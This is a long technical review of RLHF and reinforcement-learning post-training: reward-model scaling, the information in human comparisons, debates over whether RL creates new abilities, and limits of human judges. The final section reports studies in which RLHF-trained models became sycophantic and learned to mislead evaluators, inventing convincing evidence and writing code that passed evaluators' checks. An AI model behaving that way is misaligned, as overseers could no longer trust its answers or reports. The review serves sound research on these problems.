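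Two projects in 2025 used far more comparisons than the tens of thousands in the early work. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange to make 15 million pairs of better and worse answers, then trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. With more data, the models steadily improved at spotting answers that were well written but wrong, irrelevant or incomplete. Larger models also got better at identifying correct answers in mathematics, code and science. There was no such trend in predicting subjective preferences. The improvement in detecting errors gives some support to the claim that RLHF could build ability. But most of these measurements are of the reward model, and Hou and colleagues' results show that much of a reward model's improvement can fail to carry over to the language model trained with it.

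*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reached 40 million preference pairs by having people guide AI judges, though only 26 million passed the project's curation. A reward model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on this data, outperformed the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average. Machines did much of the labelling, so the project fits the broad reading of "by itself" better than the narrow one.

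A mathematical result from September 2026 suggests why returns diminish. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, imagine a pool of possible answers whose true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. Developers have M comparisons and let the policy move at most a KL divergence of K from the reference model. A fraction p of the answers in the pool is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain in quality then satisfies:

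gain ≤ s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms inside the brackets limits the gain. If K is smaller, the policy can't move far enough to use what people have taught the reward model. If the log term is smaller, the amount of data is the limit, and moving the policy further risks overoptimisation. The log appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of a large sample from a bell curve is only slightly better than the best of a smaller one. If p is 1, the gain is at most 4.9 standard deviations with 100,000 comparisons and 5.8 with ten million, so a hundredfold increase in data raises the ceiling by about 17%.

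Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern with up to 300,000 comparisons and found a close fit. A 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels instead of people, and the researchers reweighted or selected existing answers without training a policy. Ordinary logarithmic growth fitted almost as well in several tests, so the exact curve is less certain than the general slowdown.

The theorem makes two important assumptions. First, it treats the quality of each answer as independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalise, but the experiments still found a similar slowdown. Second, it assumes that the set of answers people will compare is fixed before anyone knows which are good. If developers repeatedly train the policy and collect comparisons of its new, better answers, they are no longer choosing from the original pool.

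Bai and colleagues had tried this in 2022. They updated their models roughly weekly for about five weeks and asked crowdworkers to compare the latest outputs. In a controlled test, they trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of early outputs and another on the same number, split evenly among early, intermediate and recent outputs. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the source of the comparisons mattered even when their number was held constant.

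But the new comparisons were harder to learn from. The final reward model predicted raters' choices correctly 74% of the time for early outputs, 70% for intermediate ones and 67% for the most recent. Two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. If accuracy kept falling, each round would give a weaker signal about which answers are better, though developers might offset this with more raters, more time per comparison or more capable reward models.

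### One bit at a time

Each comparison provides at most one bit of information, so people's judgements contain little information compared with the text used in pretraining. People often argue from this that RLHF can't teach a model much. The table shows the most information the judgements in these five projects could have contained.

| Project | Judgements | Source of judgements | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
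| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 comparisons | Hired raters | 8 kilobytes |
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 33,000 rankings of 4 to 9 answers | About 40 contractors | 19 to 76 kilobytes |
| Bai and colleagues | About 162,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers | 20 kilobytes |
| Wang and colleagues | 15 million comparisons | Votes by forum users | 1.9 megabytes |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 40 million comparisons | People and AI judges | 5 megabytes |

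Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, but some of them follow from others. A full ranking therefore holds at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could hold.

Disagreement between raters lowers the totals further. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If each pair of responses has a right answer and raters make independent mistakes, each rater is right about 84% of the time, and each choice carries only about 0.36 bits.

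Pretraining uses far more data and computing than human feedback does. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, by the usual rule of thumb, which implies that GPT-3 was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens. That is at least half a million tokens for every bit in InstructGPT's rankings. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the computing used for pretraining.

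Comparisons also provide only a limited kind of information. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* argues that RLHF tends to discourage robust but untidy reasoning, in which a model tries something, notices a problem and goes back. When two solutions reach the same answer, raters will tend to choose the direct one over the meandering one, though backtracking may be what enables the model to solve a harder problem. Developers could tell raters not to penalise backtracking, but they would first have to know that it was valuable.

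Judging takes more time as tasks get longer. Stiennon and colleagues said their training set took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means 2,000 to 10,000 hours, each comparison of two short summaries took about two to nine minutes.

If the task were instead a three-day piece of engineering, and an expert needed half a day to assess each attempt, comparing two attempts would take a full working day. At $100 an hour, 100,000 comparisons would cost $80 million and take more than 400 working years. If experts had to redo the work to judge each attempt, the cost would rise to $480 million. Large AI developers could pay either sum. Speed might be the greater difficulty. Bai and colleagues collected 22,000 comparisons in their roughly five weeks of updates, and matching that pace at one working day per comparison would take about 880 full-time experts.

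A comparison also leaves out much of what an expert knows. After half a day studying a design, she may know exactly which component will fail, but the comparison records only that she preferred the other design. Stiennon and colleagues suggest that raters could edit answers or explain their choices instead. An explanation can carry hundreds of bits, so the one-bit limit constrains the narrow reading much more than the broad one.

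### When a few bits are enough

Developers use each human judgement more than once. Bai and colleagues trained policies on about 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and another 369,000 written by a language model, and a reward model trained on human choices scored all the answers. A few hundred thousand human choices can therefore provide millions of rewards.

Reusing human feedback can't add information about what people want. It works because the reward model begins as a language model, which already encodes some information about what makes an answer good. Wang and colleagues' data shows how much this starting point can contribute. They trained one reward model on 800,000 pairs from across Stack Exchange and another on pairs from its mathematics board alone, and the two did about equally well on tests of general human preferences.

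Theory also offers a reply to the worry that comparisons hold too little information. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved that for many kinds of preference, an algorithm can learn from comparisons with little or no loss of efficiency compared with learning from numerical rewards. Their result is compatible with the apparently opposite theorem in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* because the two make different assumptions about raters. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the randomness in people's choices reveals how strongly they prefer one option to another, whereas noiseless choices reveal only which option they prefer.

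RLHF needs far fewer bits to select among things a model can already do than to teach it new knowledge. Bai and colleagues' comparisons contained about twenty kilobytes of information, equivalent to ten pages of plain text, so they could not have taught a model medicine. But twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility in a million, and 333 could pick out a sound proof even if the odds against it were 10^100 to 1.

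Those figures assume that every question halves the remaining possibilities. Raters can't ask such questions about proofs nobody has written. They can only compare the attempts a model makes, so they would need more comparisons than estimated. If every attempt fails, they again need intermediate answers that they can tell apart.

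## Can reinforcement learning teach a model something its starting point could not do?

RLHF could fall short of superintelligence because the model never produces a superhuman attempt, or because the judges don't recognise one. Experiments with human raters don't separate these two limits. Verifiable rewards, such as those from a program that compares a maths answer with a known solution, let researchers study the model's limit by itself. The program makes almost no mistakes, so any limit that remains comes from the starting model or the training procedure.

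The results are relevant to RLHF because RLHF and training with a checker use much the same methods. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe both in a single mathematical framework and conclude that they differ mainly in what the reward means, not in the structure of the algorithm. A model that can't learn a skill from a nearly perfect checker usually won't learn it from a fallible judge either.

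Researchers disagree about what the experiments show. Some think reinforcement learning only makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Others think it can also create abilities the starting model lacked.

### Waiting for a first success

A model has to try something before a reward can make it more likely. The usual measure of how often a model comes across a solution is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

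pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The last column of the table assumes that the model makes 64 attempts each time training visits the problem.

| Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 | Average visits until the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 92% | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 2.5% | 157 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 15,600 |

A user who tried the first problem once would probably conclude that the model couldn't solve it, but training would have a success to reinforce by about the second time it visits the problem. The last problem takes a million attempts on average to solve, and training has nothing to reinforce until one of them succeeds.

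Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show what happens to such a problem under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the experiments below. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and calculates an "advantage" for each one:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

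Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9 and each wrong answer's is about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is 0, and the problem has no effect on the model. So a model is least likely to learn from the problems furthest beyond its ability.

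### The evidence for sharpening

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. It compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards on six mathematics benchmarks, mainly using Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% with 128 attempts per problem. Tests of coding and of reasoning about images showed the same pattern.

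On the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition for American school students, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved, so the trained models hadn't simply learned to solve a different set of problems. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

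Yue and colleagues checked several other explanations. A model that makes hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess a number correctly, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly, 24 of them with at least one sound line of reasoning. The trained model's outputs were also less varied, which lowers its score at large k. Raising its sampling randomness until its outputs were as unpredictable as the base model's helped only slightly.

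Distillation trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one. Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k. Small models could therefore learn new ways of solving problems that the reinforcement learning runs hadn't produced.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards, then sampled the untrained model 64 times on each. It solved all 29. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they counted a problem as initially wrong if the model missed it in a single attempt, always choosing the most probable next token. With ordinary sampling, the untrained model solved these problems 23.5% of the time, so few of them could have been far beyond its ability.

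Their other experiments suggest that much of the early gain was in presentation. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, training mostly strengthened internal features connected with step breaks, mathematical notation and answer markers. When the researchers added those features to the untrained model's internal activity, they recovered around 80% of the gain. But another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the grader ignored formatting, so longer training also improved the reasoning somewhat.

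*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how few of a model's choices training needs to change. On 120 AIME problems, training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the untrained model write the answers, but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

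The hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model. So improving accuracy on one attempt need not lower the success rate over many attempts as much as ordinary training does. But 4% of a typical 6,200-token answer is about 250 tokens, which is a lot of help. Making the untrained model favour its own most likely answers more strongly, with no information from the trained model, gave no consistent improvement on AIME. The reward therefore changed which choices the model preferred, so "sharpening" here can't just mean more confidence in its existing preferences.

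### The evidence for new abilities

Nobody can be sure what an ordinary language model's pretraining data contained. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a model from scratch on an invented rewriting game. A rule might let the model replace "dff" with "b". The model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol in at most 256 tokens, and it was rewarded only for well-formed output that ended on the right symbol. At the harder levels, applying the rules one at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts that were not in its pretraining data.

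Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 16 problems at either of the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After long training it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on problems from the three easier levels.

The researchers could follow how this happened because every step was checkable. At first the model got better at applying single rules. After about 5,000 training iterations, it increasingly merged them. For example, if "ae" becomes "c", and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one move. By about iteration 12,500, merged moves were more common than single ones. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts worked faster at first but then stalled, because the model also copied any invalid moves in those attempts. GRPO made moves less likely if they were more common in failures than in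 successes.

The central result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. After training, it found valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also began with a task on which the model failed completely. The researchers adapted an old computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and they invented a programming language for the solutions. In one family of problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve the model, as the GRPO formula predicts.

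The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. With this reward the model began to learn, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. They then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the model ended up solving the whole family. If they had stopped the run after 400 steps, they would have concluded that reinforcement learning couldn't teach the task.

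Other work suggests that the length and design of training matter. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project in which prolonged reinforcement learning extended a model's reach on puzzles that its base model handled poorly. Cai and colleagues used a curriculum, a planned order of difficulty. They repeatedly found problems near the edge of a model's ability, gave it about 20 worked solutions from a stronger model, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary training with verifiable rewards lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the worked solutions added a little distillation, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have been enough by itself.

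### Combining old skills

Several experiments have tested whether a model that has two skills can learn to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one function to the output of another. The model could then combine functions in ways it hadn't seen and handle longer chains than any in its training. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these gains.

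The training problems had to involve combinations, though. When Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on single functions only, the model got better at those functions but didn't learn to chain them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that training on separate skills does little for tasks that combine them, although training on the combined tasks improves the separate skills too. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of controlled mathematics problems, models that had mastered two skills separately nearly always failed when a problem required both.

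Training on short combinations of problems can help a model solve longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. For a 4-billion-parameter model, adding these pairs to training raised accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training and with solution structures they hadn't seen, though some structures remained difficult.

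*Select and Improve* (2026) gives a less optimistic result. Reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five arithmetic problems only if the model had already seen worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, the model made no progress, even though it had all the separate skills. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible explanation is that the model without examples completed too few chains for training to reinforce.

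Tools allow another kind of combination. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching a small collection of documents. Some questions needed two dependent searches, such as finding a film's director and then looking up that person's nationality. With 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of searching, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the starting model solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model had missed, and missed one that the starting model had solved.

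That difference could easily be chance. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which weren't part of the training, the model gained three and lost three. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A model trained on expert demonstrations for the same questions solved only 73. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine problems that the imitation-trained model couldn't, and failed only one that the imitation-trained model solved.

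*KARL* (2026), a Databricks project, trained a search agent on two kinds of task and improved its results on four others. The agent's skills clearly carried over to new tasks, but its higher average scores could still come from greater reliability rather than new abilities.

### Why large-k comparisons can mislead

A base model can overtake its trained version at large k even if training taught the model something new. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* how the curves can cross. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. Training raises the 30% to 90% but lowers the 2% to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 51%. The crossing shows that training made the second problem much less likely to be solved, but not whether the same training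 could have made a third, harder problem solvable.

Yuan and colleagues argue that findings of pure sharpening hold only on tasks where the base model already does well given enough attempts. If the model can solve nearly every problem in 256 tries, the test leaves little room to detect a new ability.

A large k also inflates a base model's score when answers are easy to guess. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some problems, which reduces this worry for the ones they checked. Guessing is also less of a worry for programming problems, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

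Comparisons can also make a base model look less able than it is. If a model fails n times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its chance of success is below about 3/n. For 128 failures, that limit is 2.3%. Sun and colleagues' result is stronger because it covers 100 problems, for a total of 12,800 failures. That puts the average chance of success below about 0.02%, but doesn't show that it is zero. In these experiments, "could not do" means that the model did something too rarely for it to appear in the samples taken.

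Whether an improvement counts as a new capability or only as sharpening therefore depends on how many attempts the untrained model gets. Wang, Li and colleagues give the example of a five-step task in which a model gets each step right 30% of the time, and so completes the whole task 0.24% of the time. Training that raises each step to 70% raises the total to 17%, which they count as a new capability. But the untrained model would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, so by that standard the same improvement is only sharpening. With 20 such steps, the untrained model would succeed about three times in 100 billion, and no practical amount of sampling would reveal the ability.

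### What the starting model has to cover

These results fit a simple theory of coverage, meaning how much probability the starting model gives to good solutions. Since that probability is rarely exactly zero, the practical question is how small it can be. With G attempts per visit and a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO learns from a problem only if the group includes both a success and a failure. The chance of that is:

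1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

When p is very small, this is roughly G × p, so halving the chance of success doubles the wait.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that the checker makes no mistakes, and that p stays fixed until the first success. The last assumption is often wrong, because practice on easy problems can make success on a hard one more likely before the model has solved it.

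Suppose a solution has four steps and the model gets each one right 3.2% of the time, so it completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If the model is rewarded only for the complete solution and makes 64 attempts on each visit to the problem, its first success will take about 15,600 visits on average. If it can practise each step separately, 64 attempts at one step will include a success about seven times out of eight. Once the model gets each step right half the time, it will complete the whole solution about once in 16 attempts, provided it can put the steps together.

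Wang, Li and colleagues tested this idea on invented systems of algebra. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on calculations with two to five operations. After training, the models could solve some calculations they had not solved before. Accuracy on the separate steps predicted success on the full calculation, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The theory assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful when a mistake in one step makes the next more likely to fail. Some individual skills also got worse as the average improved.

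Differences between the tasks may explain why this success with single steps seems to contradict the failures reported by Yuan and colleagues and in *OMEGA*. A longer calculation in the invented algebra repeats one kind of operation, so a model has little to learn about linking the steps. An *OMEGA* problem may need two different methods, and the model has to work out how they fit together.

In the clearest successes, researchers raised p before the model had to solve the hardest problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues included easier levels, Sun and colleagues gave partial credit, and Cai and colleagues supplied a few worked solutions. A starting model therefore doesn't need to be able to produce complete solutions to hard problems, as long as it can produce the parts and training gives it a way to learn to combine them. Results are much worse where training has no apparent way to do this. On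 *OMEGA* problems that required a qualitatively new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings after training, and Sun and colleagues also found that their models did worst when a problem required this kind of change.

### What carries over to human judges

All these experiments used automatic rewards or known answers, so we can only partly infer what they imply for RLHF. The exploration problem should be almost the same, because RLHF also depends on the policy's own attempts. The KL penalty may make it worse. When Yue and colleagues added a small one, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower.

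Human judges have an advantage over a pass-or-fail checker when every attempt fails. The checker gives all the failures the same score, but a mathematician can see that one failed proof contains a useful lemma and another is nonsense. Her preference gives training a direction. Sun and colleagues' experiment with partial credit is the nearest evidence that this could matter. Partial credit got learning started on a task where the strict reward had failed, but it stalled well short of full solutions, and the model needed the strict reward to finish. Raters would have to distinguish complete proofs from nearly complete ones and prefer the failures that were closer to success. If they favoured the better-written failures instead, training would move in the wrong direction.

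The evidence for new abilities applies less well to human feedback, because it depends on rewards that stay accurate as the model changes. In the rewriting game, the reward did not depend on the intermediate steps, but invalid shortcuts still became rarer because they usually led to the wrong symbol. A human rater who judged whether each step looked plausible might reward a convincing but invalid shortcut, and training would then make that shortcut more common.

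New abilities can also take a long time to appear, and learned rewards may not stay reliable long enough. Sun and colleagues' model spent about 450 steps with almost no success before its breakthrough. In the ByteDance experiments, performance on tasks without known answers peaked partway through training. The experiments are too different for their step counts to be compared, but a run that has to stop early is less likely to reach a late breakthrough.

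People can still design a curriculum for RLHF, even under the narrow reading of "by itself", by choosing which prompts to use and in what order. That reading excludes worked solutions from a stronger model, and for a system already at the frontier there may be no stronger model.

Training on combined tasks is harder when people have to judge the results. A checker can verify the final number in a chain of ten calculations as easily as in a chain of two, but someone judging a legal argument with ten dependent parts has to follow all ten. Raters could instead judge each part separately and leave the model to connect them. If the results from the invented algebra hold more widely, the model could then learn to do long tasks that no rater had to judge as a whole. However, the other experiments on combining skills suggest that models often need practice connecting the parts too, and someone would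 have to judge that practice.

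## Can people train a system to outperform them when they are its judges?

People can train a system to outperform them at a task if they can recognise better work than they can produce. Researchers showed this in 2017 by training a simulated robot to do backflips. The method works poorly when people can't tell good work from bad, and it trains the system to do worse work when they consistently prefer bad answers. Whether this strictly limits what RLHF can achieve depends on what people see before they judge, and on whether a model can learn more from their judgements than they know themselves.

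### The ceiling argument

The best-known illustration of such a ceiling is Karpathy's thought experiment in which AlphaGo is trained on about 100,000 human comparisons of board positions instead of on wins. According to The Decoder, he expected problems because people's sense of which position looks better could be misleading, and because the program could learn to exploit errors in the reward model. Even a reward model that predicted the raters' choices perfectly would reproduce their mistakes about Go.

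David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, made a general version of the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. They write that relying on it usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the system can't discover better strategies that the rater undervalues. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. Experts who rated its moves without seeing how the games ended might well have marked those strategies down.

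Silver and Sutton also argue that a system trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each set of ideas by testing it against the world, a step that prejudgement leaves out.

Their alternative is a grounded reward, which measures what an action caused. The reward for designing a stronger material could be its tensile strength, and the reward for teaching Spanish could be the student's exam results. A person can also supply a grounded reward, for example by eating a slice of cake and saying whether it was tasty, instead of prejudging the cake from its recipe. She may have no idea why the recipe works, and it may be better than any she could have written. So in this argument, human feedback imposes a ceiling only when people judge an action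 before seeing its results.

How much this matters depends on the task. In the passage that Willison reposted, Karpathy asked how anyone could give an objective reward for telling a joke. A laugh is a consequence of the joke, even though it isn't objective. Jokes and poems are mainly meant to be read, so a reader's reaction is close to a grounded reward. But a rater who reads a bridge design learns almost nothing about what will happen when lorries drive over it. On the narrow reading of "by itself", raters have to judge anything valued for its later effects before those effects occur, while on the broad reading they can wait for the results or look up results that somebody else has measured.

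### When judging is easier than doing

Even under pure prejudgement, a system can outperform its raters, because its limit is the best work they can recognise, which may be far better than what they can do themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this on tasks that people would find almost impossible, such as controlling every joint of a simulated robot.

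A person watched pairs of clips, each lasting one or two seconds, and chose the better clip in each pair, usually within five seconds. The person kept judging new clips as the system's behaviour changed, but gave feedback on less than 1% of what it did.

The researchers judged the backflips themselves. After about 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a one-legged robot could flip, land upright and do it again. Nobody had demonstrated the movement or written a formula for it. The researchers also used 800 comparisons to teach another robot to move forward on one leg.

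They also used tasks with a known score, which they hid from the policy. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons was nearly as effective as training on the real score. The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In Enduro, a racing game, human feedback beat a standard algorithm that trained on the game's own score. An untrained policy seldom overtakes another car by chance, so it can learn little from the score, but the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, a puzzle game, the policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

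These results refute the idea that a system can't surpass the people who rate it. They are weaker evidence against Silver and Sutton, because a clip of a backflip shows whether the robot landed, so raters didn't have to predict the outcome. Enduro is a better test of whether people can judge actions before seeing their consequences. Raters approved of getting close to other cars before any overtaking had happened, and this helped because they were right that it would lead to overtaking. In Q*bert, a clip of a second or two may have been too short for anyone to predict well what would follow.

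The raters also had to see the program's current behavior as it trained. When the researchers collected all the comparisons for the game Pong at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless rallies.

Go is a particularly hard case for human judges. A player who could always tell which of two positions was better could play perfectly by comparing the positions that her legal moves lead to, so judging positions is about as hard as playing. Even so, a program can get more out of people's judgement than they can, because it can apply that judgement to far more positions. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored positions with a formula that drew heavily on human chess knowledge, and it searched many millions of them per second. It could do this using the rules of chess, which determine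 exactly which position follows from each move. Most open-ended tasks have no such rules.

Most tasks probably fall somewhere between backflips and Go. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk he gave after leaving OpenAI, Leike (2024) argued that evaluating alignment research is easier than doing it. He therefore expected people to get a more capable automated researcher by judging its work than by writing examples for it to copy. His claim is plausible for checking an argument or spotting a flawed experiment, but less so for deciding which of two unusual research directions will prove more useful in ten years.

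### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

Individual raters can be quite unreliable and still provide a good signal, as long as they make their mistakes independently. Suppose 101 people judge which of two answers is better, and each has a probability p of being right. The probability that the majority is right is:

P = the sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k)

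Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 101. The majority is right about 98% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. In the second case, adding more judges makes the majority right even less often.

RLHF can benefit from this effect without asking 101 people about every pair, because the reward model pools judgements of similar answers. The penalised objective then amplifies small majorities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the other by about 58. If only 40% of people prefer the better answer, the ideal policy divides the odds of that answer by about 58.

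Average accuracy can hide mistakes that most judges share. Suppose people are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of questions but only 20% of the time on the rest, which contain a tempting mistake. Their average is still 60%. A majority vote of 101 people will be right on nearly all the ordinary questions and wrong on nearly all the others, so its accuracy will be about 80%, and adding more judges would not improve it.

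*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study by OpenAI's superalignment team, tested how random and systematic errors in labels affect a model trained on them. The researchers trained simple classifiers on imperfect labels to mark answers to science questions as right or wrong. When the errors were random, the classifier became substantially more accurate than its labels. When the labels were equally accurate but came from a supervisor that used only some of the features available to the classifier, the classifier copied many of the supervisor's mistakes and hardly improved on it. The researchers then added random errors to one such supervisor's labels. The classifier trained on them was roughly as accurate as the supervisor's original labels, so it had filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

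Human raters make systematic mistakes too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites studies in which people missed subtle errors and approved of flawed answers that were assertive, wordy or sycophantic. Hiring more raters with the same weaknesses wouldn't correct these mistakes.

### Training against the judges

The share of tempting questions in the example stays at one-fifth, but a policy in training can change what it produces. If a certain kind of wrong answer wins approval, it will become more common. Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is an obvious candidate. A rater with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with her, while thinking she is rewarding accuracy.

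Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in which a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. But when Sharma and colleagues tested whether a model could mislead people, they prompted it to be deceptive. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF would make a model more misleading without such a prompt.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each question. In the second, a model of similar size wrote programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own. The researchers paid both groups more for correct verdicts.

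The table shows how evaluators' judgements changed after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of people's ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
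| Questions | Model of general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests per problem | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the average evaluator went from being right 57% of the time to less than 42%, worse than tossing a coin. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that often passed every test the evaluators thought of. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often.

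The programming result is only indirectly about human feedback, because no person's judgement entered the reward. Wen and colleagues instead used two simple tests, chosen because their evaluators tended to check programs this way. The test results correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the question-answering results. They found that the original code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models never received the passages. A model that can't find the right answer, and is rewarded by a judge that can't check it, can learn little except how to sound convincing. When they reran the original setup, the trained model gave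 the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

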